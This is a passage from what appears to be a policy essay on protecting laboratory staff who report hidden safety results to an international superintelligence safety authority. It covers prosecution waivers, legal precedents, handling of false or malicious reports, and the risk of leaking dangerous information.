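Each member state would also change its law so that telling the safety authority about the laboratory's work could not be a crime, even if the information was secret. The draft superintelligence agreement forbids criminal action in retaliation, but a government could claim it was only enforcing its secrecy laws, so a separate, explicit waiver would be safer. The waiver would not cover secrets from the researcher's previous job, or anything she told a journalist or a foreign government.

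Security services would object most strongly to this part of the design, with some reason, because they would have to trust foreign officials to keep the information safe. Existing law only partly addresses the problem. American intelligence staff may take classified complaints to their inspectors general and to Congress, but those are all American bodies. The EU's whistleblower directive does not change national rules on classified information.

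The strongest reply is that the waiver would need to cover very little. The member states would already share the laboratory's results, and the authority could already read them. If the researcher gave the authority only the number of a test, she would reveal hardly anything it was not entitled to see. A state that still had concerns could list the excluded subjects in advance, so that she would at least know what its waiver did not cover.

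Some states might refuse even that. The laboratory could then reserve its most sensitive safety posts for citizens of states that had signed, which would give the others a reason to reconsider. But this would punish scientists for their governments' choices, and it might exclude the people who most needed protection. If the host state refused, the laboratory should probably be located in another state.

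A state could also sign the waiver and prosecute her anyway. The draft superintelligence agreement would treat that as a violation, but the United States and China would be the first members of the council that judged violations. The accused government might therefore be one of the judges. The researcher's last resort would be asylum in another member state, which would help only if she was outside her own country at the time and could bring her family.

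Most parts of this design have some precedent, but nobody appears to have combined them.

| Feature | Closest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Channel that bypasses management | American pilots' reports to NASA; resident nuclear inspectors | An authority that answers to several states |
| Routine visits for everyone | Inspectors' right to interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Regular visits of equal length, so far only a proposal |
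| Duty to answer, with a limit on later use | The *Garrity* rule; air accident investigations | A ban that binds prosecutors in every member state |
| Protection for scientific dissent | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures | A first opinion within days, not months |
| Outside judge of retaliation | ILOAT; outside reviews of some UN ethics offices' decisions | Binding decisions, with the burden of proof on the laboratory |
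| Guaranteed post or pay | Return rights for American federal employees | Pay without proof of retaliation |
| Waiver of prosecution | Secure channels for American intelligence staff | Protection for telling officials from other countries |

### Leaks, false alarms and guarded meetings

A channel for warnings about pathogens could also carry instructions for making them, and such a leak could do more harm than the missing result. The authority should therefore accept only a description and a test number, and read the file itself on the laboratory's machines. Baker and colleagues set a similar limit for their visits. The limit works only if staff believe the file will still be there when the authority looks. Otherwise, the most conscientious may keep private copies, so the laboratory should store every result where the unit that produced it cannot delete it.

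Mistaken reports would probably outnumber correct ones. Suppose one in 200 people in a laboratory of 1,000 makes an honest but mistaken report each year, and somebody hides a dangerous result once every two years. Even if the authority hears of 64 per cent of the hidden results, only about one report in 17 will be correct. The authority could not stop a training run for every report, but it could check the records, which might take an afternoon.

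Deliberately false reports are harder to deal with. A government might ask its nationals to raise doubts about a run that mainly benefited a rival, or to file a report so they could learn from the reply what the rival was doing. The authority could limit the damage by never stopping a run because of an unconfirmed report, and by telling the person who reported only whether the decision-makers had seen the evidence. Anyone who knowingly lied would lose protection, as at the UN.

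Governments might also dismiss a true report because of the nationality of the person who made it. Russia's use of the inspectors' doubts about Douma made it easier to see those doubts as partisan, whatever their merits. The authority should therefore keep the person's nationality as secret as her name and rely on documents wherever it can.

The system could also make people more careful about what they say to each other. A manager who remarks that a test looks faulty may worry that an investigator will bring it up later. If he stops thinking aloud, the researcher loses her best chance to change his mind. Except when investigating a specific report, interviewers could help by asking what people did with results, not what they said about them. Protecting dissent would also help, because the researcher could disagree with her manager without calling him dishonest. Some conversations would still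 become more guarded, and the laboratory would have to accept that if it asks everyone what they know.
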